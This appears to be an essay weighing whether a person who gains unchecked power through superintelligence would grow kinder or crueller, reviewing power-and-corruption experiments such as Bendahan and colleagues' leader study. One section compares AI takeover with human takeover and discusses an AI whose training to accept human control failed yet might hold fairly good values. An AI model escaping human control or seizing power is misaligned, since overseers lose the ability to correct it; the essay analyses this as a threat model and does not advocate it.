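A May 2026 reply to Habryka argued that many people's extrapolated volitions are probably quite bad, and that one person's might turn out good or bad. In its example, Hitler gains perfect knowledge and perfect control over his own mind. If the knowledge comes first, he learns that Jews never caused the things he blamed on them, and his hatred loses its basis. If the self-control comes first, he worries that new ideas might make him more like his enemies, so he makes his Nazi beliefs permanent before he learns anything.

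One reader called this a misunderstanding, because Yudkowsky's proposal accounts for all the possible paths. Yudkowsky used "spread" for cases in which a person's wishes could develop in several ways, and he wanted the AI to act only where the results agreed. That might solve the problem for a carefully designed procedure, but a real victor would follow one path, in whatever order suited him.

The post offers a guess that between 5 and 50 percent of people would go on hurting others even if they felt perfectly secure. It also describes another group, who would destroy everything worth having for the sake of an idea, such as someone who ends all life because they believe all life is suffering. It suggests that character reinforces itself, because kind people want to stay kind and would use new powers over their minds to make sure of it, while callous people see no reason to start caring.

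This range is very wide and mixes revenge on a few enemies with cruelty that grows with the population. A critic of the post thought fewer than 5 percent of people would want large-scale suffering after reflection. The punishment survey by Althaus and colleagues can't settle this, because its respondents had not reflected and most of them probably spent a few seconds on each question.

### Who wins such a contest

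Even if most people would make good rulers, the winner won't be a random person. In *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, Tom Davidson of Forethought expects future AIs to have better values than the average human, because developers reward them for being kind and honest, while evolution often favored selfishness in people. But he compares only the AIs and humans that would actually seize power, and both groups are probably worse than average.

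If an AI took over, its training to accept human control must have failed. Davidson thinks its other values might still be fairly good, because an AI could be willing to break rules without having bad aims. A human who seized power would be more likely to have the dark triad traits of narcissism, psychopathy and Machiavellianism (a taste for manipulating people), and might also be sadistic or want revenge. Davidson accepts that a ruler with abundance and no rivals would have less reason to mistreat anyone, but he still leans towards thinking that a human takeover would be worse than an AI one. In the earlier racing calculation, which counted misaligned AI as 0, he would put *v* below 0 for a rival who seized power, while Habryka would put it well above 0.

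The effect of selection depends on how many stages it has. Suppose that one person in a hundred has more sadism than empathy. If such people are ten times as likely as others to reach high office, they make up about 9 percent of leaders, close to the top of Herd's range. If they are then ten times as likely as other leaders to grab unchecked power, they make up about half of the victors.

The second stage might not apply. Herd thinks whoever is president of the United States at the time will probably control superintelligence, and that person might not have to overthrow anyone. Selection would then be only as bad as it is in presidential elections.

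Some evidence suggests that people with dark traits seek out power. In the 1971 Stanford Prison Experiment, young men played guards and prisoners, and some guards became cruel. Scientific American's *An Important but Rarely Discussed Lesson of the Stanford Prison Experiment* describes later research in which people who answered an advertisement for a study of "prison life" scored higher on aggressiveness, narcissism and Machiavellianism, and lower on empathy and altruism. Some of the original guards were kind to the prisoners, and others could barely stand the cruelty, so the role didn't corrupt everyone who took it.

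But people who want power don't always get it. The psychologist Dacher Keltner argues in *The science behind why power corrupts* (2016) that people tend to gain power by sharing and showing humility, and that having it then leads them to abuse others. If he is right, victors would be better at first than Davidson fears, but power would make them worse than Herd hopes.

A reader of the May post distinguished being willing to hurt people from enjoying it. He argued that baseball players have to run, but someone who mainly loves running will do better at another sport, because running takes time away from batting practice. Similarly, a sadist who hurts people for fun wastes effort and gets a reputation that puts off allies. This is a good reason to expect callous victors more often than sadistic ones, but it is less comforting if callous rulers allow suffering as a by-product.

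### Giving students power

Real leaders choose to seek power, so we can't tell from watching them whether power changed them. Experimenters avoid this problem by assigning power at random. In *Leader corruption depends on power and testosterone*, Bendahan, Zehnder and colleagues made leaders of 162 of the 478 participating students at a Swiss business school. Each leader had either one or three followers in the same room and decided, once and anonymously, how to pay them.

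By default, a leader with one follower got 220 points and the follower got 190. The leader could give up 10 points so that the follower gained 20, or take an extra 50 while the follower lost 60. Some leaders also had a fourth option, in which they gained an extra 150 points and their followers lost 180 in total. The followers could do nothing about the leader's choice.

| Share of leaders predicted to enrich themselves at followers' expense | One follower | Three followers |
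|---|---|---|
| Three options | 39% | 61% |
| Four options | 59% | 78% |

The researchers concluded that power corrupts. But they kept the followers' total loss the same regardless of how many followers there were, so each of three followers lost a third as much as a single follower would have. Some leaders may have been less bothered by these smaller individual losses. The fourth option also offered three times the profit, so it increased temptation as well as power.

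In a second experiment, 168 leaders each made 15 decisions over three stages. Before anyone knew who would lead, about 97 percent of participants said that a responsible leader wouldn't enrich himself at his followers' expense. Some leaders gained power during the experiment, getting two more followers in the second stage and the very profitable option in the third. Among leaders who had condemned self-enrichment at followers' expense beforehand, 47 percent of those whose power stayed the same never did it in the last two stages, compared with 19 percent of those whose power grew.

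For leaders whose power grew, the predicted chance of enriching themselves in all five rounds of a stage rose from 20 to 25 percent when they got more followers, and then to 39 percent when the profitable option appeared. This timing suggests that temptation caused much of the increase. Leaders with high scores for honesty behaved better at the start, but honesty didn't protect them as their power grew. The effect of power was stronger in leaders with more testosterone.

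These results count against the idea that security is enough to make people kind. Nobody could punish or remove the leaders in Bendahan and colleagues' experiments, and many still took money from people sitting in the same room. But leaders in the second experiment earned about $59 on average, which is a meaningful sum for a student, whereas an unchecked victor would gain nothing from it.

### Power and moral identity

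Other researchers have found that power affects different people in opposite ways. DeCelles, DeRue and colleagues, in *Does power corrupt or enable?* (2012), surveyed working adults and ran a laboratory experiment. They measured moral identity, or how central being fair, kind and honest is to a person's sense of self. When people with a weak moral identity felt powerful, they acted more selfishly. People with a strong one acted less selfishly, apparently because feeling powerful made them more aware of the moral side of a decision.

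This fits Herd's account, in which power strengthens the traits people already have. Nautilus' *Why Power Brings Out Your True Self* (2017) reviews other studies with similar findings. In one, Dutch students could take tokens from a shared pool, and every token left doubled in value for the group. Being the leader made competitive students take more, because they felt entitled to, but didn't change how much cooperative students took.

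DeCelles and colleagues' result is harder to reconcile with Bendahan and colleagues' finding that honesty gave no protection. The two teams measured different traits, and DeCelles and colleagues' laboratory participants only had to feel powerful, while the Swiss leaders in the other study controlled real money. People may find it easier to live up to their principles when they are only thinking about power.

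*The essential tension between leadership and power*, by Maner and Mead, is the closest laboratory test of Herd's claim about security. In its five experiments, leaders mostly did what was good for their group, except those who wanted to dominate others and whose position was unstable. According to Nautilus, these leaders, unlike those who wanted prestige, tended to exclude talented members who might replace them, which hurt the group's performance.

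This is good evidence that insecurity brings out the worst in some people, as Herd argues. A secure victor would have no talented rivals to exclude. But the experiments measured how leaders protect their position, so they are weak evidence of how a dominating person treats subjects who pose no threat. The University of Melbourne's *Power corrupts because it inflates narcissism*, on research also led by Mead, found that giving people power made them feel more entitled to respect and more willing to exploit others. The effect was worst in those who most wanted power, and a contest for control of the world would attract many such people.

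None of these experiments comes close to testing secure, lifelong power. The students led for minutes or hours, knew they would soon be ordinary students again, and often had to face the same classmates the next week. Herd's theory is about what happens over decades, when a ruler has nothing left to want and has an honest adviser who is cleverer than he is. The experiments were too short to show slow improvement or decay. They also offered small sums to people who could use the money, so they tested power without abundance.

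### What could change people's minds

Researchers could test the adviser now by giving people control over other players' pay for several months, along with an AI that told them plainly how their decisions affected the others. They could switch the AI to a more flattering version at any time. If most of the powerful players switched, Herd should lower his estimate. If they kept the honest version and became more generous, his opponent should worry less about yes-men.

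In Gidseg's game, players paid for power over a partner's income. A longer version could show whether people change. Researchers could keep the same players for a year, make the powerful ones comfortably rich, and see whether those who began by lowering their partners' pay stopped. Habryka suggested a simpler study, a survey of whether people would want to keep believing things that were false. He thought his case would become much harder to make if many religious or political believers said yes.

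Hereditary rulers may be the best historical evidence, because they didn't have to fight their way to power. Herd's informal look at a few was a reasonable start. Historians could list every monarch who inherited a throne in childhood, score how threatened each one was, and compare executions and taxes early and late in each reign. If the safest rulers grew milder with age, that would support purification. If they grew crueller, Herd would have to explain why superintelligent advice would reverse the trend.

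Such a list would include Ivan IV, who became Grand Prince of Moscow in 1533, at the age of three. In 1570 his men killed thousands of people in Novgorod. He had grown up among nobles who fought over the regency, and he later complained that they had neglected him, so Herd could fairly say that Ivan had never felt safe. Pedro II became emperor of Brazil in 1831, at the age of five. A constitution limited his power, and he let newspapers mock him for decades, until the army deposed him in 1889.
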